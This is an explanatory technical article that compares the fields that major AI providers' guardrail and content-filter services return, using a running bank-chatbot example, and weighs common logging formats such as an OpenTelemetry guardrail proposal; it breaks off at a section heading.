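# Common reporting formats for AI guardrail interventions across providers

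## What a guardrail intervention is and why anyone would report it

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually add automatic checks called guardrails. A guardrail works outside the model's own answer, inspects a prompt, an output or a request to use a tool, and can block, change or flag that content. Any of these actions is a guardrail intervention. Vendors record their interventions using different names for kinds of harm and different scales for severity. With a common reporting format, all vendors would record interventions the same way, so that people outside those companies could read, count and compare them.

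Suppose a customer who is locked out of an account messages a bank's chatbot, threatens to come to the branch and hurt someone, and leaves a phone number for the manager to call. One check blocks the threat, and another masks the phone number by replacing the digits with a label such as "PHONE". These are two interventions on one message, and the two checks may well belong to different companies.

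### Where a request can stop

The model may decline by itself. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes such a refusal as an ordinary text response with no field to mark it. The bank has the refusal in its transcript, but anyone who wants to count refusals has to go through the text. By the definition above, this is not a guardrail intervention, although the customer could hardly tell the difference.

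Model providers also run their own filters. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer partway, the bank's software gets a response with a refusal marker and a policy category. The response carries the web's standard code for success, HTTP 200, so Anthropic warns that monitoring only error rates will miss it. Input that fails Anthropic's validation checks returns a 400 error. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filter returns either a 400 error or a marker at the end of the response, and names the category that triggered it. The provider can see these decisions across all its customers, and the bank can see its own. The person typing sees whatever message the bank's developers wrote.

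The bank can add guardrails inside its own application. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an output guardrail runs a checking function on the agent's finished text and throws an error if the function detects a problem. The bank sees all of this, but the model provider doesn't necessarily see any of it.

A gateway is a proxy that carries traffic between an application and one or more model providers, and it can filter that traffic. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells one. According to Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*, the operator chooses whether to flag, ignore or block each category of content, and the gateway logs every request, including those that pass. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard Policy* describes a gateway that sends the text to an outside service, Lakera Guard, for inspection. By default, the caller does not learn why the gateway refused a request, which makes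 it harder for outsiders to work out how the guardrails operate. The administrators' log always includes the reason. All inspected requests also appear on Lakera's platform, so Lakera holds the customer's message too.

The newest guardrails check an agent's tool calls. An agent is a model that acts through other programs, such as by looking up an account or sending an email. Microsoft lets customers scan what an agent proposes to send to a tool and what the tool returns, though both features are still in preview. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the company's programming agent would route each tool call through a classifier that targets irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. The agent's operator can see these decisions, but a bank customer normally can't.

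Guardrails at this layer don't check everything. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so an agent with no violence control on its tool calls has no violence check there, whatever the model's settings. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* states that the filter for personal data checks neither the arguments of a tool call nor its results. If the bank's chatbot fetched a phone number from the account system and passed it to a ticketing tool, the number would be unmasked in both steps, and there would be no guardrail record of either.

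So no one sees every guardrail intervention. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue that the same is true of AI incidents in general, because the signals are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers.

### What a single decision contains

A finding is one problem detected in a guardrail check. It has a category and usually a numerical score or a severity, which grades how serious the content is. The threshold is the severity or score at which the guardrail intervenes. Microsoft grades violent text as safe, low, medium or high, with threats at medium and the planning of attacks at high. Its default threshold is medium, so the bank customer's threat would trigger an intervention.

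The word "low" can refer to the severity of a text or the threshold of a filter. According to Microsoft's overview of its guardrails, the "low" setting flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, yet the overview labels it the least restrictive. Someone who finds only "violence: low" in a record cannot know whether the text was mild or the filter was strict, so a usable record has to keep severity and threshold in separate fields.

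The verdict is the guardrail's result, such as allow, warn or deny, and enforcement is what the application then does. The two often differ. Kong offers a detection-only mode for trying out new rules, in which the gateway logs the match and the caller still gets the normal response. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a product that sits in front of several model providers, describes how an operator's rule to mask personal data in prompts has different effects depending on the provider. With Amazon Bedrock, the model receives the masked prompt, but with other providers the same rule stops the request altogether.

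The bank's message has two findings with different verdicts, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research design for multi-agent systems, applies the most restrictive verdict: a block overrides a request for the user's confirmation, which overrides corrective feedback to the agent, which overrides allowing the event. Similarly, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service runs all the configured checks on an input in parallel, and if the input fails, it returns a preset message and discards the model's work. Under either design, the bank's decision would look roughly like this.

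| | Threat | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Violence | Personal data |
| Severity | Medium | None: the number is there or it isn't |
| Threshold | Medium and above | Any match |
| Verdict | Block | Mask |
| Enforcement | The customer gets a fixed refusal | None of its own, because the block covers the whole message |

A format with room for a single action per message would keep the block and drop the right-hand column.

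In software operations, telemetry is data that running software emits automatically about what it is doing. OpenTelemetry is an open project that maintains common tools for telemetry. Its *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message, a span as the record of a single unit of work, and a trace as the path of one request through all the services that handle it. The bank customer's message produces one trace, with a span for each check. A schema is the agreed set of fields in a record and the values each field may take. OpenTelemetry's *Glossary* defines semantic conventions as standard names and values that keep telemetry independent of any vendor.

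### Who would receive a common record

One use of these reports is incident tracking. An incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though definitions disagree about whether to include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The reports would go to the bank's own response team, its providers' safety teams and, for a small selection of cases, a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. These recipients need to reconstruct, in order, what the customer wrote, which checks ran, what each returned and what the application did next. They also need to know whether the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes recording one structured event per conversation turn, with a stable identifier for the policy version, and suggests that the same records could serve case review, compliance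 reporting and reconstruction after an incident. The paper presents this as a sketch that nobody has yet validated in deployment.

Guardrail records might matter most for near misses, which other high-risk industries collect systematically. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system that does so for AI. A threat that a guardrail blocks is at least a possible near miss. But the records will never be a full list of what went wrong, since a guardrail doesn't record harm it fails to detect. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them.

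By contrast, an auditor from the bank's internal audit department or an outside firm mainly wants to know whether the guardrail worked as the bank claims. To check this, the auditor needs records of the messages that passed as well as those the guardrail stopped, the threshold and version in force on the day, and the name of whoever changed them. The records also need some protection against later editing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a small set of core fields for every event, including the time, the system, the actor, the model and a digital fingerprint of the preceding record, with additional required fields for particular sectors.

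A regulator would receive much less, and mostly after something had gone badly wrong. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, and California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues read the EU definition as resting mainly on harm that has occurred, so the bank's blocked threat would probably not require a report. When an event does qualify, the authority needs to know which product and version were involved, when the problem began and when someone noticed it, who was harmed, and whether other companies have reported the same failure.

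That last question depends on a shared format far more than most of the others do, because learning one vendor's vocabulary can be enough for an auditor inside one bank but not for someone comparing forty banks.

### The case for a common format and the doubts about it

Much of the case for a common format rests on how arbitrary the present differences are. Microsoft's built-in filter can return a 400 error for a forbidden prompt. If Microsoft's gateway product sits in front of the model and sends the prompt to the company's own content safety service, the result is a 403. Anthropic's classifiers produce a 200. A bank that counted blocks by error code would get three different totals for the same behaviour, even though the codes don't reflect any disagreement about what is dangerous. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reports a scan that found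 more than 25 published formats for recording automated decisions, none of which bridged all four of the infrastructure layers that the paper distinguishes.

A bank with several providers therefore writes its own crosswalk from one vendor's categories to another's, and rewrites it whenever a vendor changes something. Or it stays with one vendor because its past records use only that vendor's categories, which is a form of vendor lock-in. Gateway companies offer an alternative. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* promises consistent treatment whichever model sits behind the gateway. This helps, but the bank then depends on the gateway's categories instead. An open format would avoid that, and the proposal for a shared core with sector extensions suggests that it could stay small.

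However, guardrails record different kinds of things. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists classifiers for hate or violence, exact-match word lists, topics the customer has chosen to forbid, detectors for personal data, checks that an answer agrees with its source documents, and checks that it obeys logical rules. A word list has no severity, and an answer that disagrees with its source documents may contain nothing harmful. For many of these filters, a shared severity field would be empty or hold an invented value. The time, place in the request, verdict and enforcement look much easier to standardise than the category and severity.

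Counts are a worse problem, because a common format makes them easy to produce. The obvious figure is the block rate, which is blocked requests divided by all requests checked. It can rise because customers are sending worse messages, because someone lowered a threshold, or because the filter has changed. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically. OpenAI's guardrails library by default reports a check that fails to run as not triggered, so a week with a broken filter can look like a week with few violations.

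Filters also differ greatly in what they catch. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ran several on the same test data, built around the EU AI Act, and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed violations and false alarms. Llama Guard 1 averaged 0.13, Bedrock's guardrail 0.28 and LLM Guard 0.51, though the products have changed since. The ranking also varied within the test. In one of its 27 parts, Bedrock scored 0.66 and Llama Guard 1 scored 0.01, while in another Llama Guard 1 scored 0.65 and Bedrock 0.06. No single conversion factor would therefore make their counts comparable. A standard record could still help if it named the filter, its version and its threshold, since readers would at least know when counts can't be compared.

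Timing is also a concern. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy organised by technique and written before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories fixes that but breaks comparison with earlier years. Microsoft already ships code that gives guardrail checks their own spans, and once dashboards and contracts depend on particular names, changing them becomes difficult. This can be taken as a reason to wait, but it is also a reason to agree on something before each vendor's private scheme becomes just as hard to change.

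Masking protects the customer's phone number only on its way to the model. According to AWS, the log of model requests, if the bank has switched it on, always contains the original text, and the detailed guardrail result includes the original number by design so that the application can use it. When records move easily between a bank, its vendors, an auditor and an authority, the number can leak from more places. Leaving out the message text would remove most of the danger, and nobody needs the text to count blocks. But auditors sometimes need it, because no outsider can check whether the filter was right about the threat or the number if the bank has deleted both from its records.

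## Reading what each provider's filter returns

Microsoft, AWS, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all document the fields that their filters return, so the bank can work out in advance what its log would contain after the customer's message with the threat and the phone number. Each provider returns the results through its API, the interface that the bank's software uses to call a model. The results are in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values.

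### Microsoft Azure

An ordinary response from Azure OpenAI contains the model's answer and two sets of filter results. Microsoft puts the results for the prompt in `prompt_filter_results` and those for each answer in `content_filter_results`. Both list four harm categories: hate, sexual, violence and self-harm. Each category has a `severity`, from safe to high, and a `filtered` field, which is true if the filter blocked the content.

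Azure also has optional detectors for content such as copyrighted text, personal data and attempts to override the model's instructions. These return no severity, but they return `detected` as well as `filtered`. The two can differ when an operator runs a filter in annotate-only mode, which reports problems without blocking them. In Microsoft's sample response, a detector finds code that matches a public repository, returns the repository's address and licence, and lets the code through, so `detected` is true and `filtered` is false. The four harm categories have no `detected` field, so a reader has to infer a detection from any severity above safe.

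If the bank ran its violence filter in annotate-only mode, the customer's threat would produce something like this, leaving aside the other categories:

```json
"prompt_filter_results": [{
  "prompt_index": 0,
  "content_filter_results": {
    "violence": {"severity": "medium", "filtered": false}
  }
}]
```

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that the personal-data detector scans the model's answers. The phone number is missing because it was in the customer's message instead.

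With blocking switched on, the bank's call would fail with the 400 error mentioned earlier and the code `content_filter`, instead of returning this response. According to Microsoft, that error should name the category, but the sample in the overview has only a general message, without a category or severity. It would help the bank to trigger a few blocks and check what comes back before designing a log around them. Routine requests can also trigger the error. In a forum post, dw-eastwind (2026, *Azure OpenAI API*) reported getting it for a product search in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment.

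When Azure blocks an answer rather than a request, the call still succeeds with code 200, the answer's `finish_reason` is `content_filter`, and usually no text comes with it. If the bank asked for three versions of an answer, Azure could block one and return the other two, so the number of blocked requests may differ from the number of blocked answers.

If the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the answer unfiltered, again with code 200. The only sign is an error object inside `content_filter_results`. A log that kept only `finish_reason` would show an ordinary answer.

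Azure's main omission is the guardrail's configuration. Microsoft's sample response has no field for the guardrail's name, version or thresholds, so the bank has to add these to the log itself. The guardrail can also differ between requests, because a developer can override the one attached to the model by naming another in a request header. Azure does return results for messages that pass if the bank uses the February 2024 general release of the API or a preview version from June 2023 onwards.

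### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

AWS's *apply_guardrail* documents a call that checks a text without running a model. The response has an overall `action` (`GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` or `NONE`), an optional `actionReason` in words, and separate assessments for six policies.

The content policy covers insults, hate, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. For each one, it reports the filter's confidence (none, low, medium or high) and the filter strength the customer set. The topic policy gives the name of a forbidden topic, and the word policy gives the matching word. The sensitive information policy gives the type of personal data, the matching text and whether the guardrail blocked or masked it. The grounding policy compares an answer with its source documents and reports a threshold and a score, where a lower score is worse.

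The automated reasoning policy translates text into formal logic and compares it with the customer's rules. It can return seven types of finding, including one for claims that contradict the rules, one for claims that could be true or false depending on missing facts, and one for text too complex to check. A finding can identify the rule involved and the version of the rule set. The findings have no action field, so the bank's application has to determine how to handle a contradiction and record the action elsewhere.

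With invented values, the bank's record would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "action": "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED",
  "outputs": [{"text": "Sorry, I can't help with that."}],
  "assessments": [{
    "contentPolicy": {"filters": [{
      "type": "VIOLENCE", "confidence": "HIGH",
      "filterStrength": "MEDIUM", "action": "BLOCKED"}]},
    "sensitiveInformationPolicy": {"piiEntities": [{
      "type": "PHONE", "match": "555-0142",
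      "action": "ANONYMIZED"}]},
    "appliedGuardrailDetails": {
      "guardrailId": "bankchat01", "guardrailVersion": "7"}
  }]
}
```

This record includes both findings from the bank's message, which makes it the most complete of the vendor records, but it is easy to misread. `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` covers both masking and blocking, so a count of that value mixes the two. The phone number has the action `ANONYMIZED` even though the block replaced the entire message. Similarly, in a worked example in AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the guardrail blocks a question about cars and returns only a fixed refusal, but the assessment still lists the user's name as anonymised. A count of masked items would include that name.

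`BLOCKED` is AWS's verdict, and it doesn't prove that anything was stopped either. This call runs separately from the model, so enforcement is up to the bank, whose own code has to read the result and withhold the message.

AWS uses a different value for the same event when it involves agents. The agent `GuardrailTrace` gives the action as `INTERVENED` instead of `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, so an exact-match search of the logs for one value misses the other.

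The guardrail's identifier and version are the most useful part of this record for an auditor. According to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the version is either a number or the word `DRAFT`, which identifies very little if people keep editing the draft. Even a numbered version fixes only the customer's settings, so the same version may behave differently after one of AWS's automatic updates. Another field shows whether the request, the account or the whole organisation imposed the guardrail. A third gives the number of characters checked and the total, which would reveal whether the guardrail had checked only part of a message.

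By default, the response lists only content that broke a rule, so a clean message produces an empty assessment. The bank can ask for the full output, which adds entries for checks that found nothing, except for word lists and the customer's own text patterns. When the guardrail runs as part of a model call, the trace described in AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* can also include the model's output, so a reviewer could see what the guardrail flagged. The confidence value rates the certainty that the text is a threat, and no Bedrock field grades how serious the threat is.

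### Google's two filters

Google has filters built into its Gemini models and a separate screening service called Model Armor, and their records have almost nothing in common.

According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the built-in filters can return `safetyRatings` with a Gemini answer in four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each rating has two scores from 0 to 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, and each score has a label from negligible to high. In Google's sample of a blocked answer, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium). Only that category has `blocked` set to true, and the answer's `finishReason` is `SAFETY`. Other `finishReason` values mark answers that Google stopped for reciting existing material, for sensitive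 personal data or for prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material.

The ratings don't include the threshold, or whether the filter used both scores or only probability. In another of Google's samples, a developer tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With the strictest threshold, the filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31. Someone reading only the record could not know that the developer had chosen the strictest threshold, or that the insults weren't aimed at a person.

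Prompts get much less. A blocked prompt has a `blockReason`, which is prohibited content, unspecified or "other". Google adds to its description of "other" that Gemini doesn't support all languages, so that value may have nothing to do with safety. If nothing blocks the prompt, the `promptFeedback` field is empty. The bank customer's threat would most likely leave this:

```json
{"promptFeedback": {}}
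```

The answer wouldn't add anything either, unless the bank had changed the settings. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, the configurable filters are off by default, and Google returns no ratings when they are off. One setting returns the scores without blocking, but Google doesn't offer it to all users. Firebase's *A safety rating associated with a GenerateContentCandidate*, part of the documentation for Google's app-building platform, warns that the probability score isn't supported when Gemini is called through Google's simpler Developer API, and defaults to 0. Someone reading the logs could easily mistake those zeros for evidence that the chatbot's responses were safe.

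Gemini's record is better than Bedrock's in that the exact model version also identifies the configurable filter, because Google doesn't update the filter for a model version it has released.

Google Cloud's Model Armor checks text on request and returns a *SanitizationResult*, which lists filters for general harms, prompt attacks, malicious links, personal data and child sexual abuse material. Each filter reports separately whether it ran and whether it found a match, and an overall field shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran. A common format should do the same. Azure puts this information in an error object, where it is easy to miss, and in many logs you can't tell a filter that found nothing from one that never ran.

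If the bank had set up Model Armor to look for phone numbers, its record would be along these lines:

```json
{
  "invocationResult": "SUCCESS",
  "filterMatchState": "MATCH_FOUND",
  "filterResults": {
    "rai": {"raiFilterResult": {"raiFilterTypeResults": {
      "harassment": {"matchState": "MATCH_FOUND",
                     "confidenceLevel": "HIGH"}}}},
    "sdp": {"sdpFilterResult": {"inspectResult": {
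      "matchState": "MATCH_FOUND",
      "findings": [{"infoType": "PHONE_NUMBER",
        "likelihood": "LIKELY",
        "location": {"codepointRange":
          {"start": "88", "end": "96"}}}]}}}
  }
}
```

The threat falls under harassment because Google has no category for violence. The finding for the phone number includes its position in the message but not its digits, so the bank could share this record with an auditor without revealing the number.

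Model Armor can also report the version of its filters, with a release date and a planned retirement date. `MATCH_FOUND` means that at least one filter reached the confidence level the bank configured. The response doesn't include that level or the action taken on the message afterwards.

How much detail the bank gets also depends on how it uses the service. When Gemini calls Model Armor itself, the response gives only `MODEL_ARMOR` as the reason for a block, according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes testing tools. To see the result for each filter, the bank has to check Google's logging service or send the text to Model Armor again. Promptfoo adds that if Model Armor is unavailable, Google may skip the check and continue processing the request.

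### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's moderation service scores text but never blocks it. OpenAI's *Moderations* documents a true-or-false field called `flagged`, plus a true-or-false field and a score for each of 13 categories. The categories, all listed in Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI Moderation*, include hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity. Most of these have narrower versions, such as `harassment/threatening`, which OpenAI defines as harassment that includes violence or serious harm. The bank customer's threat fits that definition well. The phone number would not appear in the results, because none of the 13 categories covers personal data.

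The bank can send text to the service separately or ask for scores in the same request that generates an answer. In the second case, OpenAI says the model still generates normally and tells developers to review the scores before showing anyone the output. If the bank's application then withholds an answer, only the bank has a record of that.

A score is the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text violates OpenAI's policy. The documented fields don't give the cut-off at which `flagged` becomes true. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. A developer can call the classifier by a dated name or as `omni-moderation-latest`, and the dated name is the closest thing OpenAI has to a policy version. Upgrades seem to be rare so far, since OpenAI's June 2026 developer note, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for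 developers*, still describes a classifier from September 2024.

No moderation field records whether the model declined to answer, and OpenAI's *Moderation* cautions that a refusal can itself trigger a flag. In its sample, the developer asks the model to draft a brief refusal to someone who wants to make a weapon, and a classifier may well flag that refusal because of its subject. A bank that counted every flagged output as a failure would therefore count some good refusals as failures.

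Anthropic reports a decision but no measurements. When a classifier stops a request, the response has a `stop_reason` of `refusal`, a category, and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories. `cyber` and `bio` are for requests that could enable cyberattacks or biological harm. `frontier_llm` is for help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. `reasoning_extraction` is for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and `general_harms` is for everything else in the usage policy. Using the total number of refusals to measure dangerous requests would therefore count some breaches of a commercial contract.

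If a classifier did stop the threat to the bank's manager, the category in the `stop_details` field would presumably be `general_harms`. It could also be null, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value for refusals that match no named category. The explanation can be null too, and its wording changes, so software shouldn't parse it. The field includes no score, severity, threshold or classifier version. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* states that `stop_details` is null when the answer ends for any reason other than a refusal, so a message that barely passed looks the same as a harmless one.

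Anthropic's billing rules give a hint about its classifiers' accuracy that isn't in the response. Anthropic charges for a refusal before any output in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, where it measures few false positives, but not in `cyber` or `general_harms`. Presumably the classifiers for those two categories block more harmless requests, so the bank's staff should probably treat a `general_harms` refusal with some suspicion.

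An optional feature makes these refusals harder to find. The bank can ask Anthropic to retry a refused request on a second model. If the second model answers, the response has a normal stop reason and `stop_details` is null. The refusal is recorded instead in a small block inside the answer's content, with the names of both models and the category. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model. Those later answers don't contain the block, because no classifier has refused anything in them, but the usage data still shows that the second model produced them. The customer is still getting a different model because of a guardrail, so a common format would need a rule on whether such answers count as interventions. The definition used so far doesn't settle this.

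### The schemas side by side

The table sets out what each response contains, assuming that the bank calls the service directly.

| | Azure OpenAI | Bedrock Guardrails | Gemini filters | Model Armor | OpenAI moderation | Anthropic classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | Each prompt and each answer | One check of an input or output | Each prompt and each answer | One check of a prompt or answer | Each input and output | One response |
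| Categories | 4 harms, plus optional detectors | 6 policies, one of them with 6 content types | 4 harms, plus fixed filters | 5 filters, one of them with 4 harms | 13 harms | 5 policy areas, or null |
| Scale | Severity in 4 levels; yes or no for detectors | Confidence in 4 levels; scores for grounding; otherwise a match | Probability and severity, each as a label and a score from 0 to 1 | Confidence or likelihood level | Score from 0 to 1 | None |
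| Action | Error, finish reason and `filtered` | Intervened or none; most findings also have their own action | Block reason, finish reason and `blocked` | None | None | Refusal |
| Policy version | Not in the sample response | Guardrail ID and version | Tied to the model version | Filter version and release date | Name of the classifier | None |
| Reason | Category | Text, plus the matching topic, word or rule | Code and category | Filter and category | Category | Category and text; both can be null |
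| Allowed content also recorded? | Yes, in current API versions | On request, with exceptions | Not by default in recent models | Yes | Yes | No |

No row has the same entry in all six columns, and no field name appears in all six. Two vendors may also use the same word, such as "medium", to mean different things, which is a problem of translating between scales.

The last row matters because, with Anthropic or with Gemini's defaults, the bank can't see how close permitted messages came to the threshold. It can still calculate a block rate with any of these providers, since it can always count its own requests. But if customers' messages slowly became more threatening without triggering a block, Azure's severities or OpenAI's scores could show the change, while Anthropic's responses could not.

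### Between the response and the log

A field that a provider returns may still never reach the bank's log, or may reach it in a form that nobody can interpret.

When Claude declines in its own words, the stop reason is `end_turn`, the same as for a helpful answer, so a log that leaves out the message text won't show the refusal. This also distorts comparisons between models. If the bank moved from a model that usually declines in its own words to one with a classifier in front of it, the number of recorded interventions would rise even if customers got exactly the same help. Batch jobs have a related problem, since Anthropic returns a refused request as a "succeeded" result.

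Streaming complicates this further. Chatbots often send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, so a filter may stop an answer that the customer has already half read. On Azure, the last piece includes the marker showing that the filter cut the answer. With Anthropic, the stop reason is null in the first event of the stream and arrives near the end, in a `message_delta` event. A logging tool that saved only the first event, or lost the connection before the end, would record an unfinished answer with no sign of a refusal.

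Azure also has an asynchronous mode, which shows text to the user before the filter has finished checking it. Microsoft guarantees a signal within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending content, so the user may see a couple of paragraphs of abuse first. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output after a refusal. That is sensible for the conversation, but an investigator may need the discarded text to know what the customer saw. None of the response fields covered here records how much text was on the screen when the filter acted, so the bank's application would have to log that.

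Streaming can also change the number of records. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* says Model Armor can collect a whole stream and check it once, or check each piece as it arrives and return a result for each. The same answer might then produce one record at one bank and dozens at another. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a similar setting, which lets the operator choose how many tokens (short units of text) the gateway collects before sending them to AWS for inspection. A smaller number means faster rejections but more guardrail calls. Counts from streamed traffic are comparable only if the records from one answer share an identifier.

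Gateways can replace the provider's result with their own, so the same Bedrock verdict can reach the bank's software under different codes. By default, Kong's policy turns Bedrock's detailed assessment into a 400 error with the message the bank wrote for the guardrail. A badly formed request also returns a 400, so the calling software can tell the two apart only by the message. Kong's "stealth" mode returns a 403 error with only the words "request forbidden". Its "verbose" mode returns a 403 with the whole AWS assessment, including the matching text and the bank's AWS account number, so Kong recommends it only for trusted callers. WSO2, which makes another gateway, wraps a Bedrock result in its own code, 900514, and lets the operator decide whether to include the assessment.

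The gateway translates failures in the same way. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy*, which covers messages between agents, returns 403 when content violates Azure's policies. It returns 503 when the call to Azure fails, but only if the operator has disabled "fail-open", the setting that lets traffic through when a check can't run. With fail-open enabled, the caller gets no error during an Azure outage. The policy has no obvious equivalent of Azure's own marker for a missing check, so the bank should find out whether the gateway logs such failures elsewhere.

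This can make it awkward to change providers. In a Databricks forum post, *Add AI Guardrail results into response?*, Rjdudley described a company considering a move from Azure to Databricks' gateway. Azure includes its filter results in the response, and in every chunk of a streamed response, so the company's log table captures them without extra work and staff can analyse them there. Rjdudley asked for the same from Databricks' gateway. Azure's results can also appear in Microsoft's tracing data, in a vendor-specific field used in a query published by KQL Search.

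The bank can best capture the record when the provider's response first arrives, before a gateway rewrites it. If another company runs the gateway, the bank would need to ask for its logs as well as its responses. Kong's log, for example, records which policy matched and whether the match was in the request or the answer, but includes the matching content only if the operator enables that. A raw Bedrock record contains the customer's phone number, so the bank would want to strip the `match` field before storing the rest.

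## Choosing a standard to carry the record

After the bank has captured a provider's response, it has to store the decision in a form that other software can read. It could invent a format, but every dashboard, auditor and new supplier would then have to learn it. There are two obvious open standards to build on: OpenTelemetry, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which gives alerts from different security products the same fields. (ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, matters mainly for legal duties.)

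Choosing OpenTelemetry does not fully settle what guardrail records mean. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. OpenTelemetry's transport protocol moves records between programs, and its semantic conventions define what the fields mean. Guardrail records can already use the protocol but mostly lack conventions of their own.

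### What OpenTelemetry has agreed so far

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions define a span for each model call, agent run, tool call and document search. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call's span after the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4`. Other fields record the provider, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. Message text is optional and off by default.

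OpenTelemetry used to keep these conventions in its main repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the creation of a separate repository to 5 May 2026. Wang reports that these conventions moved there in June, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page.

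Holloran (2026) reports in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the new repository still had the status "Development" in early December, so names can still change, as some already have. The field for the provider used to be `gen_ai.system` and is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. One count of cached tokens has `cache_creation` in its name in the list that OpenTelemetry moved, but `cache_write` in Holloran's post. In June, the new repository's description had only the word "TODO" where the schema address should have been. The bank should therefore store the version of the library that produced each record, since a reader in 2028 won't be able to tell what the fields meant from the label "OpenTelemetry format" alone.

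OpenTelemetry does not seem to have adopted a guardrail convention. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields that moved to the new repository, and none of them concerns guardrails. The page also lists nine operations, including `chat` and `execute_tool`, but none for a guardrail check. Wang's list from August shows that the new repository has since added planning and memory operations, but no guardrail operation. If the maintainers have merged one since August, it is still unfinished, like the rest.

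Some of the bank's record fits into the existing fields. `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` can hold Anthropic's `refusal` or Azure's `content_filter`, but not the category. A prompt that Azure blocks is harder to record because it produces an error. Holloran's sample code for Anthropic's models saves the HTTP status as the error type. If the bank used the same code with Azure, a blocked threat and a badly formed request would both appear as `400`.

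The closest existing fit for a finding is the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event, which is intended for scores that rate a model's answer. It has four fields: a name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The bank could already record "violence" as the name and "fail" as the label. But OpenTelemetry warns that a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. The event also has no field for whether the message was blocked.

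### The `apply_guardrail` proposal

Anyone can propose a change to OpenTelemetry by opening a pull request on GitHub, and maintainers decide whether to merge it. Pull request 3233, from December 2025, is the most detailed proposal for guardrails. It adds an operation called `apply_guardrail`, which gives each guardrail check its own span. The guardian fields identify the guardrail that ran, and the target fields identify what it inspected, such as a prompt or a tool call. The policy fields identify the rules it applied, and the decision fields give its verdict. A separate event describes each finding, so one check can report several.

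Microsoft's library for tracing agents uses very similar wording. In that library, Microsoft recommends making each guardrail span a child of the operation it protects, and allows several guardrail spans under one operation. The bank's message would then look roughly like this, with invented values and plain labels instead of the proposal's field names:

```text
chat bank-model
├─ apply_guardrail
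│    guardian   threat filter, version 7
│    target     customer's prompt
│    policy     conduct rules, version 3
│    decision   deny
│    finding    violence, severity medium
└─ apply_guardrail
     guardian   personal-data filter, version 2
     target     customer's prompt
     policy     privacy rules, version 5
     decision   modify
     finding    phone number
```

This keeps both findings and, because each check has its own span, shows how long each one took. Microsoft's version also has a method for recording an error on the span, so an outage can be distinguished from a clean result. In several of the vendors' own responses, the two can look the same.

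The trace doesn't show that the customer received a fixed refusal. As in Bedrock's record, a count of "modify" decisions would also include a masking that the block had made irrelevant.

The bank must also decide where to attach the guardrail spans. If its application blocks a prompt before calling the model, there is no model call to serve as the parent. The bank could attach the span to the agent's run instead. But dividing blocked requests by model calls would then give the wrong block rate, because the denominator would leave out the blocked requests.

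### What the reviewers disputed

Reviewers of pull request 3233 raised several problems, and most of them would affect what the bank could learn from its own records.

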